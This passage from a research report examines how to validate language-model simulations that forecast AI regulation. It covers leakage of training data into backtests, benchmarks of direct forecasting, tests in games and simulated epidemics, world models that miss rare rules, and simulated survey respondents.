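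A better check for leakage is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the model's cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one that has a different cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, but no significant drop for three other leading models at theirs, although the test could have missed drops smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. In the experiment with planted reports, the drop at the cutoff was about twice the true average improvement from leakage, but even half of 0.078 would be larger than many of the differences between forecasting methods.

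### What the remedies cost

The table compares five ways to reduce leakage.

| Remedy | Effect on realism | Longest forecast it can test | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only events after the training cutoff | High | Usually months | Few, all from one period |
| Freeze a copy of the web | Limited to the documents collected | Depends on the language model's cutoff | Hundreds so far |
| Tell the model to ignore what it knows | Looks high, but knowledge still leaks | Decades | Many |
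| Disguise names and dates | Removes useful facts | Decades | Many, if the disguise works |
| Use a model trained only on old text | Low, if the model is weak | Decades | Many |

#### Events after the training cutoff

This is the most reliable remedy, and Yu and colleagues used it for the Social World Model. But stated cutoffs are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. It may have guessed the date, because newspapers had already discussed the visit. Even so, it is sensible to allow a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff. For a model whose weights anyone can download and store, the release date is a strict limit on how recent the training data can be.

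Backtesting only on events after the model's training cutoff leaves a short test period. GPT-5.5's cutoff is December 2025, so with a three-month margin a backtest could start in March 2026. By December 2026, that gives only nine months, too few to test even one twelve-month forecast. An older model would allow longer tests but would be weaker.

All the cases also come from the same stretch of history. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American policy in 2025. A forecaster who assumed the right winner of the presidential election would do better on many questions at once than one who gave both candidates a realistic chance. A simulation could gain the same advantage if its language model happened to favour the winning party. Testing from several start dates, with different major events in between, makes a simulation less likely to keep benefiting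 from such luck.

#### Frozen copies of the web

A frozen archive prevents the leaks that come from live search. Bench to the Future, a benchmark from the forecasting company FutureSearch, provides an average of about 20,000 documents per question, all from before the question date, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *FutureSim* (2026) replays the news day by day, so a forecaster can revise its answers as articles appear. Its 330 questions were settled between January and March 2026, after the cutoffs of the models it tests.

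A forecaster using a frozen archive can't look up anything its creators left out, which *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) criticises. Ranking can leak information in a frozen archive too, if a recently trained program selects which of the old documents to show.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) combines an archive with a program that generates new questions for any date. On about a quarter of its 287 questions, forecasting systems built on eight leading models did worse on average than a constant answer of 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have a similar record. If it always gives the likelier answer 75%, the other answer will turn out to be correct a quarter of the time, and on those questions it will do worse than a constant 50%.

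A simulation needs the archive only for its starting state, because the rollouts generate everything after that. But using an archive does not remove what the language model learned in training.

#### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

If a language model could ignore everything it learned after a given date, researchers could use all of recorded history for backtests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this by telling nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when answering about 470 questions from Metaculus. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%.

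Leakage may not explain all of the remaining gap. A model that knew nothing after 2022 would probably also do worse on the later questions, since they lie further ahead. A second test avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

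Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. When models trained for reasoning were told to reason step by step without using later events, 98.8% of their explanations mentioned none. Yet the gap between their scores on old and new questions was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. A simulated cabinet meeting could likewise reach the real cabinet's decision because the model remembers it, even if the transcript contains no anachronisms.

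Other researchers have tried to make the instruction work better. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) has the model list relevant events from before the cutoff, with their years, and then answer. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains a model by rewarding it for respecting the cutoff date, which reduced measured leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on tasks such as ranking stocks and predicting court decisions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the model's explanation into separate claims, dates each one, and bases the forecast only on those dated before the cutoff. Such filters can catch an explicit mention of a later event, but a model that knows the outcome may still select or weigh the permitted facts in a way that points to it.

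#### Disguised names and dates

An analyst can also replace "Italy", "ChatGPT" and "March 2023" with invented names and dates. Zhang and Stadie expect this rewriting to make the language model less inclined towards the real outcome, but note that it can't prove a backtest is uncontaminated. The analyst can test the rewriting by asking the model which real case the description is based on. If it guesses correctly, the rewriting has failed to hide the case. The model would probably still recognise a description of a regulator blocking the world's most popular chatbot soon after a major release.

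Removing more detail makes the case harder to recognise but also harder to forecast. For example, a forecaster in 2023 could have used the Italian regulator's past decisions, but a well-disguised case has to leave them out. A related approach, which Lee and colleagues suggest for training forecasters, is to use events that a model recalls poorly. In a backtest, this would favour obscure decisions, whereas forecasts about AI usually concern prominent ones.

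#### Models trained on old text

A model trained only on text written up to a certain date has no knowledge of later events to ignore. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A simulation could therefore start in any of those twelve years, and one starting in 2013 could cover more than a decade. In a test on share prices, models with access to later text earned significantly higher simulated returns than models without it, so leakage can be mistaken for skill at investing.

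In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They then measured how poorly it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, using the number of bits per byte needed to encode each description. This number rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise after the training cutoffs of several historical models, but a fairly flat trend for a modern model.

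But a model's surprise at a text depends partly on the wording, so it isn't a forecast of the event described. The vocabulary in a description of a television broadcast would surprise a model trained on text up to 1913, even if the model had assigned such an invention a high probability. To test forecasting, researchers would have to ask the model for probabilities in the language of the time.

Collections of old text can also contain later information, when documents are misdated or old books include modern introductions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) calls training from scratch the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, but that guarantee holds only if all the training text predates the cutoff. Some later information did get into talkie. An earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some information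 about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

The larger drawback of dated models is that they are less capable. On a set of easy school science questions, the 1913 model got 43% right, compared with 77% for a modern model little more than half its size. A model that struggles with these questions is unlikely to simulate a cabinet well. The gap is smaller for recent cutoffs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports models within a few percentage points of leading open ones on standard benchmarks. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of its own dated models as a conservative lower bound, since leakage doesn't inflate it and a stronger model might do better.

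The most practical way to test a simulation of AI laws is probably to run the main test on events after the cutoff and a second test over a longer period with dated models. The second test could show whether errors grow over several years, even if the forecasts are poor.

### The forecasts a simulation has to beat

A simulation's score means little until an analyst compares it with the scores of simpler forecasts on the same questions. In the first section's example, where a fifth of releases lead to a restriction, always forecasting the base rate of 20% scores 0.16, while always forecasting "no change", a 0% chance of a restriction, scores 0.20. The analyst should calculate the base rate from cases before the start date, because a rate calculated from the test cases would use the outcomes being forecast.

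For quantities such as the number of firms using AI, the baselines should also include a trend line that continues recent growth. A forecast of no change can be hard to beat over short periods, as in the Social World Model's results, but a trend line is often a better baseline over several years.

Suppose the simulation scores 0.14, better than both simple forecasts, but the same language model scores a better 0.12 when asked the question directly. The simulation has some skill, but all of it may come from the language model, and the simulated steps have made the forecast worse. You can only find this out by comparing the two forecasts. Skilled human forecasters are also a useful baseline, since an organisation could hire them instead.

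An average Brier score, where lower is better, can also hide poor results on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives only the base rate on the other questions averages 0.125. One who gives only the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10, which looks better. An analyst who cares about serious AI incidents should therefore score forecasts of them separately.

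### How good direct forecasts are now

Language models have quickly improved at direct forecasting. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that the models would catch up in late 2026.

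By July 2026, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several language models, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions.

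In summer 2026, a Metaculus team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier. They still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually. In another Metaculus tournament that summer, bots held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company.

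Some of this accuracy may come from market prices included in the prompts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest rates in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast indicated that it had relied heavily on market information. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster the market price and measuring how much each improves on it. Many questions about AI laws have no market, so a builder should also test direct forecasts made without prices.

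Training can make even small models good direct forecasters. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that other language models wrote from news articles. A typical question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model reads up to five news extracts, gives an answer and states how likely it is to be right. Training rewards it for being correct and for giving an accurate probability.

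The resulting model, OpenForecaster, performed about as well as models with more than 100 billion parameters on 302 questions from May to August 2025. Its forecasts about events up to 2028 also contradicted each other less, with logical violations down by 44% on one measure. Chandak and colleagues found that both parts of the reward mattered, since rewarding only correct answers made the probabilities worse, and using only a version of the Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on 40% of the questions.

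Leakage also had to be removed from the training questions. Before filtering, 40% of them contained the answer somewhere in their text, and training on such questions could make the model worse at forecasting. Someone building a simulation could train a direct forecaster on a similar collection of questions, which would give the simulation a stronger baseline to beat.

### The experiment that is missing

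A search in late 2026 found no published study that compares a simulation of governments and companies with direct forecasts by the same language model on the same political questions. The closest is the one-day price test on Polymarket by Ni and colleagues, in which rollouts improved one model's forecasts and slightly worsened another's. The success of Green's human role-players is a reason for optimism about simulation.

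A direct test would use several hundred questions about decisions by governments and companies, all settled after the language model's cutoff. Every method would start from the same documents and use the same language model:

- one direct forecast
- the average of many direct forecasts, using as many model calls as the simulation
- a direct forecast after the model has written out several possible scenarios
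- plain rollouts of the simulation
- rollouts guided by tree search, with the corrections that this requires
- a direct forecast by a model that has read a summary of the rollouts

The comparison includes averaged forecasts because extra computation can improve a forecast without any simulation. The written scenarios would show whether thinking through the steps is enough without separate actors and a recorded state. If the last method beats the averaged forecasts, the rollouts contain useful information even if their own probabilities are poor. The researchers should use earlier questions to fit the same kind of overconfidence correction for every method, and publish their analysis plan before seeing the results.

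Leakage can bias the comparison even when the simulation and the direct forecast use the same language model. It might favour the direct forecast, which can reproduce a memorised outcome in one step, while a simulation has to reach it through a long chain of decisions. But it could also favour the simulation, if the Game Master's output draws on memorised history and steers every rollout towards what really happened. The main test therefore has to use events after the model's training cutoff.

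The number of questions needed depends on how much the difference between the methods' scores varies from question to question. If the difference in Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average difference of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 440 independent questions, and detecting an average difference of 0.01 takes about 1,760. To keep the questions close to independent, the set should cover many countries and several kinds of technology.

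A hundred rollouts per question would be enough for this purpose. At a probability of 20%, their sampling error adds only 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. The three-actor simulation described earlier needs 192 calls per rollout, so 440 questions would take about 8.4 million calls.

The test should also include conditional questions, such as how likely a serious incident is if a reporting law passes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the open problems for AI forecasters, so a simulation may have more room to improve on direct forecasts for these questions. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If a quarter of the proposed laws pass, they would need about 1,760 conditional questions to get 440 scores.

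## Testing in artificial worlds with known outcomes

In an artificial world, such as a strategy game or a simulated epidemic, researchers can impose a condition instead of waiting for it to come true. They save the world's state, ask for forecasts, and then run the world forward as often as they like. The outcome can't leak into the forecasts, because it doesn't exist yet when they are made.

Researchers can also estimate an event's probability by replaying an artificial world many times, whereas history provides only one outcome. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 30%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.01. On any single question, the difference varies by about 0.08 due to chance, so it would take about 500 real questions to detect it reliably. With 1,000 replays, researchers can measure the event's probability to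 within two or three percentage points and compare both forecasts with it directly. They can also study rare events, since an event with a 1% chance will occur about ten times in those replays.

### ForecastBench-Sim

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests how well language models forecast games of Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. The game's own rule-based AI plays every civilisation. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give the language model a report with maps, a log of events, and tables of each civilisation's money, cities and technologies. In one game, the Komi civilisation has 19 cities at that point. One question is whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240, and a matching question is how many it will have.

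The test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, all about outcomes 30 to 210 turns ahead. To put the quantities on one scale, the researchers divide the CRPS by a fixed range for each quantity, such as 40 for cities and 2,000 for gold. In the main results, which average nine models, the mean Brier score rose from 0.205 at the shortest horizon to 0.264 at the longest, and the normalised CRPS rose from 0.134 to 0.639.

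Someone who had not read the report could score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, and at the longest horizon the models did worse than that on average. The result for quantities is also poor, since a forecast spread evenly over the whole range scores at most 0.33 if the outcome lies within it. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had read the reports correctly.

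The models badly underestimated the chance of low outcomes. Each model's forecast included a level that the outcome should have had only a 10% chance of falling below, but for treasuries 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the outcomes fell below it.

The companion study *Is Capability a Liability?* found that more capable models were better at forecasting quantities in the games 30 turns ahead but worse at 210 turns. They recognised accelerating growth sooner and extended it further, so they overshot by more when a war or a collapse ended the growth. The same pattern appeared in artificial epidemics, but not in series that grew steadily before a similar fall. It also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, though not influenza. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, so a test that used only the Brier score would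 have missed the problem. Investment in AI could also grow quickly and then fall, so a forecaster should ask for a full distribution and score it with the CRPS.

### A thousand replays

The June test scored each question against a single continuation of the game. In November, a second paper with the main title *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) ran each saved world 1,000 times and tested 24 models. It also added Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, and Starsim, a program that simulates epidemics.

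For Freeciv events with a probability between 5% and 95%, none of the models beat a base rate calculated from other games. The best model's forecasts were typically off by about 32 percentage points from the true probability, compared with 27 for the base rate. The nine models that beat the base rate for rarer events were those that gave the lowest forecasts overall. Forecasters of AI laws can't calculate a base rate from parallel worlds, so any base rate they used would be less accurate.

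In Micropolis, 940 questions were about events with a probability of 5% or less. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some overestimation is inevitable because the researchers selected events that were in fact rare, and a forecaster with incomplete information can't always tell which events are rare. The size of the error also depended on how the researchers asked. Even so, a builder should not simply ask a language model for the monthly chance of a serious AI incident, because an error of this size would grow over a twelve-month rollout.

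### Changing the world and replaying it

In the June study, Lee and colleagues also copied saved games and changed one thing in each copy, either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. They told nine models about the change and scored their forecasts against the altered game. Every model's revised forecasts were closer to the outcome, on average, than its original ones.

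The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165, but it rose to 0.360 when the condition was a real change, the switch to a republic. The comparison shows that the model responded to the change and not just to the word "if". A higher Brier score is worse, so the comparison does not show that the response was right. These were small pilots, and the researchers ran each altered game forward only once, so luck may have affected the scores.

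In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven language models. They continued each suitable saved game with a change, without it, and with a placebo change that should have made almost no difference. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. But in the main setting, all eleven estimated its size less accurately than a forecast of no effect, and nine had errors more than 30% larger than that forecast's. Most models also changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change. Models predicting Diplomacy games made a similar mistake.

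GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 60% larger than that of a forecast of no effect. When Li and colleagues gave the model software tools and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns, its error was 13% smaller than that of the no-effect forecast.

In the November study's epidemics, conventional equations were still useful when there was no vaccine. Only 7 of 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations, which used no information beyond the report that the models had read. The models also forecast infections after a vaccine had reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population, and there all 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine.

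### Whether skill in a game carries over

Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between Brier scores in Freeciv and on ForecastBench, which asks about real events. The correlation was 0.63 for questions about the game 30 turns ahead, but only 0.17 at 150 turns. With the three simulators of the November study, the correlation was 0.37 with ForecastBench, 0.90 with a real-world test from Metaculus, and 0.86 with one from Prophet Arena.

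General ability could explain much of this agreement, since a strong model tends to do well on any test. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for general ability, the correlations fell to −0.25 with ForecastBench, 0.59 with Metaculus and 0.67 with Prophet Arena, each too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A correlation also compares only how models rank, so the best model in a game may still be a poor forecaster.

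The November study found that forecasts were too low too often in both a game and real data. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time in historical measles outbreaks at 20 weeks ahead. This can be consistent with the finding that capable models overshoot, because these percentages count how often a forecast is too low, whereas a few enormous overestimates can dominate an average CRPS.

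Freeciv's opponents follow fixed rules and don't adapt as people would. It is also unclear how hard the questions are for humans. In the June study, ten people answered 24 of them, and their combined forecast scored 0.154, about the same as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers (0.152).

### Accurate models that lose

A search for the best action needs a world model that is accurate in the situations that decide the result. Average accuracy over all situations can hide errors in those few. In *CivWorldBench*, Kimi K3 forecast the game better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But when the three advised another model on how to play, that model scored slightly lower with Kimi K3's advice than when it reviewed its own plan, and higher with advice from either of the other two. The comparison covered only 36 worlds, so it is only weak evidence.

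*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 pairs of world models for Atari games. The model that better predicted the result of the chosen action led to a better game score in 16 pairs, the same score in 28 and a worse one in 12. These results only weakly support the paper's claim that accuracy is a useful proxy for success.

Large prediction errors can make planning worse than acting at random. In the artificial software project that Schwoebel and colleagues built, a search using a program that matched the real rules scored 7.5, while random actions scored 3.8. A search using a language model's own predictions scored 0, partly because the software treated unreadable answers as predictions that nothing would change.

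In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín isolated the effect of a single missing rule in a small chess-like game where players try to capture each other's general. If neither has done so after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about half of games between competent players but only 2.5% of random games, most of which end much sooner.

One player searched with a version of the game that lacked the rule and treated such endings as draws. This version was right about more than 98% of the states the player's search visited. Yet the player's win rate, counting a draw as half a win, was 0.404 against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 0.495 when both sides had the full rules. Each figure comes from 2,400 games.

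The version of the game without the rule was written by hand, so that it differed from the real game in no other way. Aguilar Martín also had a language model write the game's code from a description that left out the rule, using the method of Lehrach and colleagues. Nine of the 20 programs passed every test on their sample of about 40 random games. Their win rate in play was 0.345, even lower than the handwritten version's, probably because they had other small faults too.

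### The rare-rule law

If a random test run triggers a rule with probability r, it misses the rule with probability 1 − r. The chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the cost of the missing rule to get the expected harm from relying on the test:

harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − rarity)^N

"Rarity" here means r, so a rarer rule has a lower value. The table shows how likely a rule is to escape the test.

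| Share of random runs that trigger the rule | Escapes 20 runs | Escapes 100 runs | Escapes 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.60 | 0.08 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

In the chess-like game, the missing rule lowered the win rate from 0.495 to 0.404, a drop of 0.091. A rule that comes up in 2.5% of runs has a 0.60 chance of going unseen in 20 test runs, so the expected harm is 0.091 × 0.60 = 0.055. With 100 runs, it falls to 0.007. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rule at least once, a tester needs about 3/r runs, where r is the fraction of runs in which the rule comes up. That is about 120 runs for the 2.5% rule and 3,000 for the 0.1% rule.

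The probability of escape is exact, but the harm from an escape has to be measured. Aguilar Martín treats this harm as the same for rare and common rules. In support, raising the move limit from 30 to 100 cut the share of random games that reached it from 44% to 7%, while the share of competent games that did so stayed between 18% and 28%. A rule that rarely applies in testing can therefore still matter often in use.

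The law covers only rules that never come up in the test. It leaves out cases where a rule comes up but the language model fails to add it to the program.

### Why more examples did not repair the model

If no test run triggers a rule, a program with that rule and one without it fit the records equally well, so no language model can identify the right program from the records alone.

But the language models also failed when the records contained the rule. In one experiment, Aguilar Martín gave two GPT-5.4 models 54 real examples of the rule and allowed 12 rounds of repair, but neither model worked it out. In another, the error messages showed the correct result next to the program's wrong one, yet all 12 programs still lacked the rule, though nine were right about everything else. Artificial examples, built from positions that could not arise in play, damaged the larger model's program so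 badly that almost all its predictions were wrong.

When the written description included the rule, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt, and the resulting player was about as strong as its opponent. The models seem to have translated the description into code without inferring what it left out. In one trial, Claude Sonnet noticed the contradictory examples but concluded that its program already matched the specification. Apart from a few trials with Claude and Qwen, the tests used GPT-5.4 models, and stronger models may do better.

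### Testing the situations a planner reaches

Competent players and random players end up in different situations, so a test on random games can miss the positions a planner will face. Aguilar Martín built an extreme example called Beacon. Each of two players has a hidden type, and on each of eight turns only one of two moves is safe for that type. An unsafe move loses at once. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the earlier moves.

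A faulty program got the opponent's type wrong only in the last round, which two random players reach with probability (1/2)^16, or about once in 65,000 games. The program made no errors in 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games against a correct opponent. Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players. Competent players always reach the last round, so that one game exposed the fault.

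If a program passes N random runs drawn after it was finished, the tester can be 95% confident that it errs in no more than about 3/N of random games, or 0.15% for 2,000 runs. In Beacon, every competent game ended in a way that came up in only that small fraction of random games, so a program could pass the test and still get those endings wrong.

Testing on competently played games also showed that the chess-like program was incomplete, but the language model did not find the missing rule, so someone had to write it down.

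### What this means for simulated societies

A simulation of AI laws could easily omit an important rule that is rarely used. Suppose an emergency power allows a cabinet to withdraw a product without a vote in parliament, and the builder doesn't know about it. If the power matters in 2.5% of past cases, a backtest on 40 independent cases has a 36% chance of including none of them. The simulation could pass the backtest, and a search run for an AI company could then select a strategy that depends on parliament being slow.

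The builder should ask lawyers and former officials which powers exist, including any unused for decades, and add them to the written rules. After running the search, the builder should look for past cases that resemble the recommended branches. A good record on quiet months is little reassurance if those branches pass through an emergency. Experts can also read the branches and look for missing responses. This check is weaker than the one in Beacon, where the true rules were available to generate the competent game.

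Researchers could also use artificial worlds to test the whole method cheaply. They could give a team records from a game with unfamiliar rules, have it build a simulation, and compare the simulation's forecasts with direct forecasts by the same language model. Researchers could then replay the game to settle hundreds of questions within days, including conditional ones. A failure would be a warning, but it wouldn't prove that the method fails in the real world, because language models are trained on far more text about real governments than about an invented game.

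Success in an artificial world would show that the method can work when the rules stay fixed and every player follows them, but not that simulated ministers choose as real ones do. Li and colleagues state that results on their benchmark do not validate policy recommendations for human societies. An artificial world also contains only the kinds of event that its designers programmed, so a method could correctly estimate the chance of every disaster in Micropolis and still leave out the kind of AI incident that leads a government to act.

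## Comparing simulated populations with real people

Whether a government acts after an AI incident depends partly on how the public reacts. Forecasts about jobs or the spread of AI products depend even more on what workers and customers do. A simulated population represents these people with hundreds or thousands of language-model personas, each standing for one member of the public. Researchers have tested simulated populations more thoroughly than simulated governments because they can survey the public and run experiments on it, which they can't do with cabinets.

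The tests range from weak to strong:

| Test | What researchers compare | What a simulation can pass and still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The output with a reader's idea of how people behave | Any number |
| Survey averages | The share of personas and of people who give each answer | Who holds which view |
| Individuals | Each persona's answers with those of one real person | How people respond to something new |
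| Experiments | The effect of a message or event on personas and on people | What happens when people influence each other |
| Collective outcomes | The course of opinion, adoption or protest over time | The same outcome under new conditions |

### What most studies check

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. Twenty-two used subjective judgement as their main evidence, including 15 that relied on it entirely. In many of the 22, people rated whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers had a language model do the rating, in the worst cases the same one that had produced the behaviour. About half of the 35 studies made some objective comparison with outside data. One person classified all the studies, so another reader might have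 classified a few differently.

Believability is weak evidence that simulated people behave like real ones, because untrained people have trouble telling AI text from human text. Statistical comparisons find clear differences. For example, language models write longer and more polite messages than people do. Other studies checked whether their agents reproduced a well-known pattern, such as fake political news spreading faster than other fake news. The language models were probably trained on the research that reported the pattern, so this test suffers from leakage.

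Larooij and Törnberg ask for operational validity, meaning that the output is accurate enough for the simulation's stated use. A simulation meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects arguments online should reproduce what users share and whom they connect with. Matching their writing style helps little. For the release question, the simulation has to predict how much public concern rises after an incident, but its simulated voters don't have to sound like real ones.

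Most of the studies also ran their simulation only once. If a protest movement succeeds in that run, nobody can tell whether it would succeed in 90% of runs or 10%. Cost is one reason for this. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 agents with ten interactions each per step need 100,000 calls to a language model over 100 steps. In June 2025 that cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives half a million dollars for the more capable model, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

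### Survey averages

The simplest numerical test is to ask personas the questions from a real poll and compare their answers with people's. In one early study summarised in *AI-generated survey data*, the votes of GPT-3 personas had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with real votes in American elections, although the method failed for independents. In another, ChatGPT personas rated their feelings towards social and political groups. The estimated relationships between traits like ideology and those feelings differed significantly from those in the human survey in 48% of cases. Of the relationships that differed, 32% had the opposite sign. A simulated survey can therefore produce a reasonable average and still mislead its user about which kinds of people like which groups.

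Recent tests suggest that simulated averages are reliable mainly for familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions its error reached 12.8 points, and newer language models did not help. An earlier test, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, found that switching to GPT-5 and adding information about turnout and attitudes sometimes made the results worse, with an error of 11.3 points on immigration.

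Verasight published both reports and sells surveys of real people, so it gains if synthetic surveys fail. But the Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, reached a similar conclusion. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), it reports that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

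A language model's training data may include hundreds of polls on a president's approval, but few or none on a new AI law. Forecasters should therefore expect errors towards the upper end of this range. If ministers in a simulation act once 60% of the public is worried, and the true figure is 50%, an error of 12.8 points could trigger a restriction that the real public did not demand.

### Matching individuals

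A digital twin is a persona that imitates one particular person. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins from interviews with 1,052 people and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85 on survey questions. Normalised accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers when they retake the survey, and their twins match 68% of the original answers, the normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 0.85. According to *AI-generated survey data*, the method had no advantage in economic games, which test what people do with money rather than what they say.

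Later tests have been less favourable. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their digital twins in 19 preregistered studies. The twins drew on each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, yet the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, which means the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people.

Simulated twins can have high accuracy and low correlation at the same time. If 85% of people answer yes to a question, twins that always answer yes are right 85% of the time, but their answers contain no information about any individual. A test of twins should therefore include a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer.

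Describing people in more detail has not solved the problem. The research platform Prolific surveyed 996 Americans and simulated them with increasing detail, from no information to full interview transcripts. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that the researchers recommend such simulations only for exploration. Prolific recruits human participants, so it too has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

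*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with what people wrote online, rather than with what they told pollsters. Three small language models predicted how a given user replied to a post or news article in English, German or Luxembourgish. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 3,800 users per language and tested it on 650 others. They gave it up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, a biography that a larger model had written from those replies, or both. The table shows how much Llama-3.1-8B's predictions differed in meaning from the real English replies, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better.

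| Information about the user | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Earlier replies were more useful than a biography, which is a reason to build personas from records of behaviour. But the fine-tuned model did as well with no information about the user as the original model did with all of it. Most of the improvement came from learning what online replies look like in general, and after fine-tuning, information about the individual added little.

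A simulated population can also start to sound more authentic while becoming less accurate. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning made the simulated replies about the right length but moved their meaning further from that of the real replies. Even in English, the fine-tuned model's reply could differ in meaning from the real one. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the simulated user replied, "You should be grateful you have a job," while the real user sympathised.

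Larger models might do better. The test included only users who had replied, so it also left out the decision of whether to reply. That decision matters a great deal to a forecaster, because most people who see news of an AI incident write nothing.

### Predicting the results of experiments

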